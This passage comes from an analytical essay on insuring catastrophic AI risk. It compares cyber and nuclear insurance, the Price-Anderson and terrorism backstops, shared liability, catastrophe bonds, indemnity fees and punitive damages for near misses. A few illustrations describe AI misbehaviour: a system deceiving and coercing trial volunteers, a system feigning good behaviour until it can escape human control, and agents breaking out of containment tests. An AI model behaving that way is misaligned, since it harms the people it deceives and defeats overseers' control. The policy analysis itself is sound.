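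Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned from these failures. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on annual questionnaires. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second login step and software that detects intruders on each device. He concludes that insurers can make safety conditions useful even when they can't calculate an accurate discount.

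Trout also cites loss ratios as evidence. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, and he gives 40–60% as the usual target. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the average cyber loss ratio was only 32.4%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to their previous levels.

These figures show that insurers could make money from cyber risk, but they don't measure whether customers became safer. By Trout's standard, a ratio below 40% suggests that customers paid too much. He also acknowledges that insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophic losses, and that a good overall ratio is weak evidence that they priced each customer correctly. Neither side cites a measurement of how cyber insurance affects the number of successful attacks.

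Trout argues that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and sector, would discourage excessive activity because it rises as the company deploys more AI, though it wouldn't reward care. This effect would be weak for the largest developers. The $160 million premium is about 0.25% of the annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026, and no company of that size would slow down to save so little. The insurer would instead have to use its power to refuse cover.

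Insurers could inspect frontier AI developers more closely than they inspect most cyber customers. They can't afford to look closely at thousands of small customers, but insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention. A $2 billion policy would easily justify a team of engineers. However, each developer would have a lot of bargaining power, because an insurer with only five developers as customers could lose a fifth of its business by offending one.

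### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear power is the best precedent for insurers that inspect a few very dangerous customers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, covers the liability of US nuclear operators, though it pays only the first layer of a large loss. It has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and inspects plants regularly. The inspectors give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

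Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the US nuclear regulator and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators created INPO after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to set standards and review one another's plants. The correlation suggests that ANI's inspectors notice real differences between plants. It would be stronger evidence if we knew that the inspectors hadn't relied on the same information as the other two bodies.

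Insurers' estimates of nuclear risk also look good in hindsight. A 1981 study calculated that nuclear premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years, a risk 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is encouraging for causal models, because insurers had very few accidents to learn from.

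There are two reasons for caution. A premium includes charges for uncertainty and capital as well as expected claims, so unless the study removed those charges, the insurers may have thought accidents were rarer than one in 400. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, an accident that hadn't happened when the 1975 report was written, although Trout dates the insurers' accurate pricing to the 1970s.

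Trout also credits insurers with part of the more than tenfold fall in serious incidents at US reactors. But the government regulator and INPO were also working on the same plants, and he doesn't separate their effects from the insurers'. Nuclear power therefore shows that insurers can inspect competently alongside a strong regulator, but provides much less evidence that they could replace one.

### Mutuals and specialist insurers

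Both ANI and the nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, specialise in a single industry. Trout finds broad agreement among researchers, including sceptics of insurers as regulators, that specialists can be good at reducing losses. They understand the technology and know their customers well. General insurers usually wait for claims data, which is sensible for chatbot errors but useless for a catastrophe that might happen once.

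A specialist that covers the whole industry can also keep more of the benefit from its own research. If an insurer in a competitive market spent $50 million developing a better way to contain AI agents, a rival could wait for the developers to adopt it and then offer them a lower premium, because the rival would have paid nothing for the research. A single insurer has no rivals to undercut it, and studies have found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

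Mutuals add a further incentive, because members pay for each other's accidents. If five developers shared losses equally, a $500 million claim against one of them would cost the other four a combined $400 million. They would therefore want the mutual to inspect that developer thoroughly, and their own engineers would know what to look for. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done in similar programmes. He also reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers regulating successfully involve mutuals.

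Famous successes are a biased sample, and AI developers might make poor members of a mutual. They compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators, most of which don't share a customer base, and may not want a rival's engineers examining an unreleased model. Trout expects a mutual to be independent enough because no single member would control its board, but the members could still agree to tolerate a dangerous practice that all of them found profitable.

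Trout warns that antitrust law would stop a mutual from excluding an AI company arbitrarily, because federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts. If cover were compulsory, refusing it would shut down a competitor of the mutual's members. To refuse cover, the mutual would need published safety standards and good evidence that the applicant had failed them.

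### Insurers compared with paid verifiers

The main alternative is to have independent verification organizations (IVOs) check developers, as several recent bills propose. Weil compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, so a strict agency risked losing customers. A developer could shop for a lenient IVO in the same way.

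Defenders of IVOs answer that the government would license them and could revoke the licence of any that graded too leniently. Weil replies that the government would then need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments. If it had that expertise, it would have much less reason to outsource the work. This is a good objection to relying on licences alone, but a regulator could catch bad IVOs with less work than inspecting everything itself, for example by rechecking one certificate in ten.

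The usual example of a trustworthy private verifier is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they were paying for the fires, and Weil argues that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. But a company's AI agent can wreck the network of someone who never chose the product, so customers put less pressure on developers to prevent that harm.

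The same distinction limits what AIUC's technical standards and audits can do. Trout and colleagues describe how these should work for smaller AI companies. Business customers want to see insurance, the insurer demands certain safeguards, and the AI company adopts them to win the contract. This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it gives a developer much less reason to protect strangers unless the law requires insurance that also covers harm to them.

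Weil's comparison is also a little too favourable to insurers, because developers would choose and pay them too. An insurer that is too lenient will eventually lose money, but perhaps not for a long time. In the example, the chance of any of the three accidents happening is about 2.6% a year, so the insurer has a 77% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could underprice the policy, collect bonuses and retire before anyone noticed. Weil accepts that having money at risk isn't enough, and adds that insurers need adequate capital and that developers should still pay part of each loss.

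He claims that a government could supervise insurers without AI expertise, since it would only have to set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. This works if the regulator makes each insurer hold the full $2 billion, as in the example, but that rule also makes the capital charge so large. If insurers could hold less because they considered an accident unlikely, the regulator would need to know whether they were right.

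Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake in the most extreme risks than a paid auditor. In the example, the stolen model accounts for about 89% of the expected harm to society but only 9% of the insurer's expected claims, because the insurer pays $2 billion whether the damage is $10 billion or $500 billion. An insurer that followed its financial incentives would therefore spend most of its effort on the other two scenarios.

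Weil proposes public oversight of these extreme risks. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Legislators could impose the same duties on IVOs, so his case for preferring insurers to IVOs is much weaker for these risks than for losses insurers can pay.

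## Paying for losses larger than private insurance can cover

A $2 billion policy would cover 1% of the losses from a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer could pay some of the rest, but its competitors, investors or taxpayers would have to pay what remains, or victims would go uncompensated. Congress has dealt with this problem twice before, for nuclear accidents and for terrorism, and several proposals for AI borrow from those schemes.

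### The Price-Anderson Act

In the mid-1950s, insurers considered $10 million a large liability limit, and they could probably have raised no more than $20 million worldwide for any single risk. A reactor accident could cost far more, so insurers formed pools to share the risk, raising the available cover to $60 million. Manufacturers were still reluctant to build reactors. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a vice president of Westinghouse, which later became the largest reactor maker, testified that the company wouldn't build even a test reactor unless Congress protected it against public liability.

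Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, before private companies had built a nuclear plant, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Plant operators had to buy private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that insurers could provide. The Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Companies like Westinghouse had an obvious reason to exaggerate their fears of liability, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) also describes the limits as crucial to establishing the industry.

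In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with the industry's own. If an accident anywhere in the country used up the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor would have to pay part of the remaining damage. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. At first owners could be charged up to $5 million per reactor, so this layer grew as more plants opened. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report prepared for Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, the federal layer for large reactors ended in November 1982, when regulators licensed the 80th. The owners of 80 reactors could be charged up to $400 million in total, which with $160 million of private insurance was enough to cover the old cap.

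| | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60m | $140m | $500m |
| Payments by reactor owners | None | $315m | $15.8bn |
| Federal indemnity | $500m | $105m | None |
| Cap on liability for one accident | $560m | $560m | $16.3bn |

Today each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. Owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so victims could wait about seven years for the full amount. The government protects operators from liability beyond the insurance and these payments. Congress could vote to pay victims more, but the Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

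In exchange for the cap, operators accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Other property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant depend entirely on this scheme for compensation.

### What Three Mile Island tested

The largest claim so far came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't need, which some did. The insurers also repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by local residents. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

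Insurers spent about $71 million in total, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses. The claims came to far less than the insurance available, which was $140 million according to the Commission and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Three Mile Island is good evidence that private insurers can pay victims quickly. The industry layer remains untested, because no US reactor owner has ever had to pay for an accident at someone else's plant.

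Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, though the Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion. If a single US reactor caused $200 billion of damage, the scheme would pay about 8%, and Congress would decide what to do about the other $184 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors. If three US reactors were involved, the cap would rise to $47.8 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the higher estimate.

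Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents. Supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers very little. Both can be right, because a promise to absorb a company's losses is valuable to the company even in years without a claim.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. Reddy argues in a short essay that retrospective premiums gave operators a reason to watch one another and helped lead to INPO, the industry's safety body. But when operators created INPO after Three Mile Island, an accident elsewhere could cost them only $5 million per reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million. Operators were probably more worried about a loss like that at their own plants, or a public backlash against nuclear power. Today's $158 million would be a stronger incentive, though it is still small compared with the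 damage a major accident could do.

Weil objects to copying the cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense only in a law whose main purpose is to compensate victims, because it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe.

The scheme would also be harder to run with fewer companies. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15.8 billion at about $166 million each, but five AI developers would owe about $3.2 billion each to raise the same amount. Legislators would also have to decide what to count when setting payments. Under Price-Anderson, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors can count as one reactor, which cuts its maximum payment from $996 million to $166 million. If an AI law charged per model, developers could reduce their bills by combining several models into one, without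 making anything safer.

The time limit on the government's authority to protect new reactors would be easier to apply to AI. The original Act set the limit at ten years, and Congress renewed the authority in 1965, 1975 and 1988, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. Reactors that already had the protection kept it even if the authority lapsed, so Congress could revise the terms at each renewal without leaving existing plants uncovered. In 2024, Congress extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

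### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, reinsurers withdrew first, leaving insurers unable to pass on the risk, and many insurers then stopped offering the cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers again and committed the government to sharing the largest losses.

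Congress set the following terms when it renewed the programme in 2019:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, and the year's insured losses exceed $200m |
| Insurer's deductible | 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered |
| Federal share | 80% of losses above the deductible |
| Cap | $100bn of insured losses a year |
| Expiry | End of 2027 |

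Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in the relevant premiums last year and receives $700 million in claims from an attack that meets the trigger. The insurer pays the first $200 million, which is its deductible. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. If insured losses nationwide passed $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that had met their deductibles would have to pay the excess.

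The government charges nothing in advance. After an attack, it can recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, but the surcharge rate is the same whether or not a business protected its buildings well.

The programme requires insurers to offer cover but lets most businesses refuse it, whereas an AI insurance requirement would oblige developers to buy it. Congress might need to impose both requirements, since a duty to buy is of little use if nobody sells. A federal backstop, such as the one Allen wants Congress to introduce in stages, would reduce the amount an insurer could lose, but the insurer would still have to price its own share. Terrorism insurers had an established business to return to, but there has never been much of a market for catastrophic AI cover.

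### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the other frontier developers to pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and can't afford the damages. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which US insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. It resembles the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums, but the other developers would normally pay after the responsible company had run out of money.

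Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. This is the weakest part of his plan, because all three measure a developer's size more than its care. A developer that contained its models better during testing would owe as much as before. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, so the formula would have to include something like an insurer's inspection results.

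The larger incentive would come from developers watching each other. A company that may have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to ask how that competitor tests its models. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Large US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients, which is some evidence that competing AI developers could too. However, AI developers might have to let rivals examine secret products, which law firms don't usually have to do.

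Sharing losses could also make a developer less careful. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the developer pay all it can before anyone else contributes. He also considers having the others pay earlier, for example when bankruptcy would let a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor buy the developer's technology. But if a developer had $50 billion of its own and its rivals started paying after the first $20 billion, it would have $30 billion less at stake than it does now. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay, which would restore some of its incentive to be careful if it survived long enough to repay the loan.

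He argues that the present arrangement already creates moral hazard, because the public bears any losses a developer can't afford. Under his plan, other AI companies would bear those losses, and they are better able than the public to reduce the moral hazard. This is a good reply as long as the responsible developer pays before the other companies do.

### A government indemnity with a price

Trout proposes that the government take over developers' liability for disasters too large to insure, and charge them for it in advance. Any company that trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run.

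He argues that taxpayers are already exposed to these disasters, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a critical industry collapse. Charging a fee would at least raise money beforehand, and could also encourage care if the fee reflected the risk. The old nuclear indemnity fee didn't reflect the risk. The government calculated it from a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower it only by designing a smaller plant.

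To set a better price, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, the experts predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 35% do. Those who said yes earn a reward because their answer was more common than predicted. Those who said no lose, because 65% gave that answer but the group expected 80%. People tend to think their own view is more common than others realise, so if they expect most of the group to be honest, they should expect to earn the most by giving their real opinion.

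Developers would still have a reason to underreport their own risks, because a high estimate raises the fee. Trout therefore proposes excluding each company's answers when calculating its own fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. He also proposes fining companies that collude and rewarding whistleblowers. One advantage of the method is that developers could reveal how dangerous they think a model is without disclosing the secrets behind that judgment.

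The survey could lead experts to answer more honestly, but they could still be wrong. Like an insurer's causal model, it would miss any accident that nobody had imagined. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. In his example, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one using the same amount would get the same estimate. The fee would discourage large training runs, but to reward safeguards it would also have to depend on what each developer does.

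Trout would spend some of the fees on the shared safety research that developers neglect. His funding formula has the government add more money when several companies support the same project. A project would receive $4 million if one developer gave $4 million, but $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, with the government adding the other $12 million. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. A company could draw more government money by secretly splitting its contribution among several donors, so the programme would need rules against fraud.

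A government indemnity is a subsidy if the developer pays too little for it. Suppose the government promises to pay up to $100 billion, and the chance of a disaster large enough to use all of it is 1% a year. The promise is worth $1 billion a year before any charge for uncertainty. If the developer pays $100 million a year, taxpayers are giving it $900 million a year, even though no payment appears in the budget until something goes wrong. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether public money should support private technological risk in areas that, unlike vaccination and renewable energy, don't clearly produce public goods. This objection is strongest when a company could pay the full fee and stay in business.

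### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI.

The developer sets up a separate company that sells the bonds and keeps investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a return, much like an insurance premium. If no defined catastrophe happens before the bonds expire, investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of the money goes towards compensating victims. Because the money is already set aside, this compensation doesn't depend on whether an insurer or a competitor can pay.

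The article assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10–14% of the bonds' value a year, more than the 6–10% that insurers mentioned to Trout. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of a $200 billion loss.

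To encourage care, the annual payment would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. No such index exists yet. The organisation producing it also wouldn't lose money if its ratings were wrong, a problem Weil sees with other paid evaluators. Investors would lose money, but they could demand a higher return from every developer instead of studying each one.

Everyone involved would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. If the bonds paid only after a court awarded damages, the decision would probably be accurate, but victims might wait years. Paying after a measurable event would be quicker. The article's example is an AI system that independently acquires more than a certain amount of resources, but a system could do that without hurting anyone, and one that shut down a power grid might not meet the definition. The bonds could instead pay when AI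 losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. This avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. That would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

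Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably cause AI shares to fall at the same time as the bonds that insured against it lost their value. Many investors already own those shares through ordinary funds, so they would lose money on both. They could protect themselves by betting against technology companies, but they would presumably want the developer to cover the cost.

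The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators assume. That may be right, but investors could also refuse because they didn't trust the index, feared a dispute over the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

### A $200 billion loss, layer by layer

Suppose a developer's model shuts down power across a large region and causes $200 billion of harm (all figures in this example are invented). The developer has $50 billion that a court could recover, a $2 billion insurance policy and $500 million of catastrophe bonds. Four rivals each owe up to $10 billion under a shared liability law, and the government has promised up to $100 billion.

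| Who pays | If AI companies keep their value | If AI companies can pay only half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2bn | $2bn |
| Bond investors | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| The developer | $50bn | $25bn |
| Four rivals | $40bn | $20bn |
| Government | $100bn | $100bn |
| Victims, uncompensated | $7.5bn | $52.5bn |

The second column is more realistic. After such an accident, customers might abandon AI and courts might order other developers to withdraw similar models, just as those developers were billed for their share of the losses. The money from the insurance and the bonds would still be available because people outside the AI companies had set it aside, but the two layers that depend on AI companies would both shrink. The other developers might also need several years to pay, as reactor owners would, so the government would probably have to advance the money and collect it from them later.

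The layers also affect whether the developer prevents the accident. The precaution from the earlier examples costs $0.3 billion a year and halves a 1% annual risk. It saves the developer $0.25 billion a year on its own expected losses and a little over $0.01 billion on insurance and bonds, assuming both prices reflect the precaution. These savings are less than the cost, so the developer skips a precaution that would save society $1 billion a year.

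A federal promise at a fixed fee doesn't change this decision. But if the fee tracks the risk, halving the risk saves the developer another $0.5 billion a year, and the precaution becomes clearly worthwhile. In this example, the government's pricing of its layer matters far more than the insurance policy does. An accurate fee would be hard to set, but a rough one could still work, because the developer needs to save only about $0.04 billion more to change its mind.

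The rivals also have a reason to help. Suppose the precaution cost $0.4 billion, leaving the developer about $0.14 billion short of breaking even. The four rivals would together save $0.2 billion a year from the lower risk, so they could pay the difference and still come out ahead. But each saves only $0.05 billion and would prefer the other three to pay. The same free-riding could weaken the peer monitoring that Friedman hopes for, because a company that spends money inspecting a competitor shares the benefit with everyone else. A mutual could solve this by charging all its members for inspections, while shared liability alone would leave the companies to negotiate who pays.

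### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after a near miss, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The harm is small enough for a court to deal with, but it shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to reach its goals. A more capable system with the same flaw might do something much worse. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face may be a real example of a near miss.

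To make a developer pay for the whole expected harm, a court would set each award at the cost of a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Award for a $500bn catastrophe | Award for a $16tn catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.5bn | $16bn |
| 100 | $5bn | $160bn |
| 10 | $50bn | $1.6tn |

In the middle row, a developer with a 1% annual chance of causing the $500 billion catastrophe would expect one near miss a year and a $5 billion award each time. Halving both risks would save the developer $2.5 billion a year, exactly what society would gain. The developer would therefore buy the $0.3 billion precaution, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe. No other proposal that uses only the courts brings a developer's incentive so close to the public's.

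This depends on whether the developer can pay the awards. If insurance can provide at most $20 billion, the developer would need its own money to pay three of the six awards in the table. Weil accepts that punitive damages won't deter the worst catastrophes if near misses are rare.

Courts would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe before any catastrophe had happened. Trout expects the results to be inconsistent and thinks developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Developers could also reduce their punitive damages by hiding small failures, or by training models to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Courts would then see fewer near misses even though the danger had not changed.

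The US Constitution may prevent such large awards anyway. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy the Due Process Clause, which protects defendants from arbitrary punishment. If the clinical trial patients received $10 million in compensation, nine times that would be $90 million, less than 2% of the $5 billion award in the example. In 2007, the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil wants to punish a risk to outsiders who haven't been harmed, which seems even harder to justify under that rule. Trout concludes that the proposal may violate the Due Process Clause and would require a major change in tort law.

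A legislature might avoid some of these problems by setting a penalty for defined near misses and having developers pay it to the government. Courts could still reject an excessive fine, but a jury wouldn't have to choose the amount. Combining punitive damages with a federal indemnity could also leave taxpayers paying for the punishment. The Price-Anderson Act prohibits punitive damages in at least some cases where the government has promised to pay, though Arceneaux and colleagues say it is unclear how far the prohibition extends.

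### Harms no payment can repair

Some catastrophes might come without a near miss. Weil describes an AI system that understands its situation well enough to behave well until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system could go on to kill everyone without first causing a smaller accident that a court could punish.

"Apocalypse insurance" is a proposal to put a price on this risk anyway. Ordinary liability insurance for human extinction would be almost free, since the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Supporters therefore want developers to pay people now for putting their lives in danger. They compare this to a neighbour who must pay for the right to do something that might destroy your house. Critics reply that a payment made before the event isn't insurance. The name is indeed inaccurate, since the payment works more like a charge for imposing risk.

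One rough calculation starts with experienced forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It values the world at 20 years of global economic output, or about $2,000 trillion, with no separate value for human lives, and spreads the expected loss over 77 annual payments. AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 for every person alive. If the risk were 10%, they would owe about $2.6 trillion a year. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

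The idea also assumes that people would agree to the trade. Someone struggling to pay for food might accept $12 a year, or a much larger risk for $1 million, while someone already rich might refuse any amount. A developer can't endanger only the people who accept, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would let a single person stop the developer. A developer could also offer people a share of its future wealth instead of cash, but this wouldn't reduce the danger. The writer who set out the idea doubted that governments could make it work and favoured having them stop AI development until people understood how to do it safely.

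Trout's indemnity fee is a more practical version of the same principle. The government would charge a fee based on expert estimates of the risk, including the risk of disasters after which it couldn't pay anyone. He compares the fee to a pollution tax. It could make dangerous training runs less attractive, and the research it funded might reduce the risk. But a tax lets anyone who can afford it go ahead. A company that expected to earn trillions of dollars from a new model might pay $100 billion and take a risk that most people would reject.

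Governments don't normally rely on a charge alone when a mistake would be deadly and impossible to reverse. Weil, who prefers liability for most AI risks, says society may need an approval system like the one for new medicines if near misses turn out to be unlikely. A developer would then have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. Permission to proceed would depend on the regulator's judgment of the evidence instead of the company's finances.

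An approval agency would still need a way to recognise a dangerous model. Weil doubts that regulators can currently write rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. Without such rules, the agency could test for known dangers, but it would have to refuse permission whenever it couldn't rule out a catastrophe that its tests might miss.

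## Whether the requirement must come before highly capable systems

A mutual, an industry pool or a federal indemnity would take time to set up, and AI systems could become much more dangerous while developers, insurers and governments argued about the terms. An insurance requirement might therefore have to be law, with cover already available, before such systems exist. The requirement can now only precede systems more dangerous than today's. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

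### The case for acting early

The argument is scattered across several authors, and some of its steps are reconstructions.

1. A requirement changes what a developer does only if it applies before the harm. This is a reconstruction from the theory of deterrence.
2. Insurers need years to build risk models and commit capital. Cyber insurance supplies the documented example, and the extension to frontier AI is a reconstruction.
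3. Nobody can compensate victims for some harms afterwards. Weil makes this argument.
4. Developers gain political power as they grow, so a requirement becomes harder to pass. This is a reconstruction.
5. The first catastrophe may come without a useful warning. Weil makes this argument too.
6. Legislators should therefore pass a requirement, and leave insurers time to prepare, before anyone builds a system that could cause such a catastrophe.

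The claim about conduct is close to true by definition. A policy bought in March can't pay for an accident in February, and an inspector hired afterwards can't have prevented it. But a duty to insure can change behavior before anyone buys a policy. In Shenzhen, uninsured firms improved their environmental record, apparently because they expected insurers to look at it later. Similarly, a law passed in 2027 that took effect in 2029 might change what developers did in 2027, if they believed the law would survive. A requirement that Congress enacted after a $50 billion accident would still apply to every later model, so acting late would be useless only if society couldn't recover from the first accident.

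There is little direct evidence on how long insurers need to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, and they expect it to be too late for a proportionate response if that work starts only once the risks are unmistakable. But their argument is about governments, not insurers. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, but no law required anyone to buy it. Trout reports that insurers made the effort to model nuclear and terrorism risks after governments pushed them to provide cover. Insurers have little reason to start before a law gives them customers, so a legislature that waits for them to be ready could wait indefinitely. This is a good argument for passing a law early, but it doesn't show that the duty to insure should also begin early.

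Weil points out that some harms could not be compensated. That is a strong reason to prevent them but a weaker reason to choose insurance, since no policy could pay for them either. An early requirement would help only if the safeguards insurers demand for smaller accidents also prevent the largest ones.

The claim about political power has the least support. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown more than thirtyfold since Trout's 2025 figures, and that money can pay for a lot of lobbying. But reactor makers won a liability cap in 1957, before private companies had built any nuclear plants, because Congress wanted the plants. Large developers might also welcome a requirement that smaller rivals couldn't meet. Weil raises another way growth could matter. If governments take over the leading laboratories as the technology becomes more powerful, both liability and an insurance requirement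 would lose much of their force, because officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

Weil argues only that some of the worst risks are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first as a warning. The containment failures of 2026 don't refute this, because they were warnings about agents that break out of tests and are little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

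### The case for waiting

The first argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on AI being safe, is that insurers price from past losses, and there are hardly any from AI. Allen warns that a federal backstop created before the data exist would be "authorized in the dark". Legislators setting a required minimum for coverage would face the same problem, with little to guide them in choosing between $500 million and $20 billion.

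Waiting would do little to help insurers price the worst accidents. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 90%, and if the yearly chance is 5%, it is still 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help an insurer tell the two risks apart, even though expected claims are five times higher for the second. Trout adds that insurers usually respond to a new catastrophic risk by leaving the market.

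The market might also develop without a law. Allen cites insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to grow as cyber insurance did. Their evidence supports waiting for the market to cover ordinary losses, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes because the new AI policies have small limits.

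If the requirement took effect before insurers offered the cover, it would also in effect ban any developer that couldn't put up its own money. Some people would welcome a halt, but this one would be accidental, and its length would depend on insurers' willingness to take on the risk instead of anyone's judgment of the danger.

Early rules can also lock in the wrong design. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, but changing the threshold would still have required a new bill. An insurance statute would contain several such choices, including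 the minimum coverage, the harms it covers and the developers it applies to.

An insurance requirement would also be a barrier to new companies. A $2 billion policy might cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is 8–13% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research, but only about 0.2–0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Trout suggests letting the required amount rise with a company's activity. Delaying the requirement wouldn't remove the barrier, because it would help only the companies that grow in the meantime, and later entrants would still bear the heaviest burden. In 2025, for example, the same policy would have cost Anthropic 6–10% of its annualised revenue.

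Finally, insurance could displace direct regulation. Trout accepts that effective private regulation might stop governments from developing their own expertise, but replies that private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety standard or technology and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags. But Winter and Bullock point out that even the leading plans for private governance need a competent public office to supervise the private regulators. Legislators might put off creating that office on the grounds that insurance had already dealt with AI risk, and an early requirement would let them do so sooner.

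### The Collingridge dilemma

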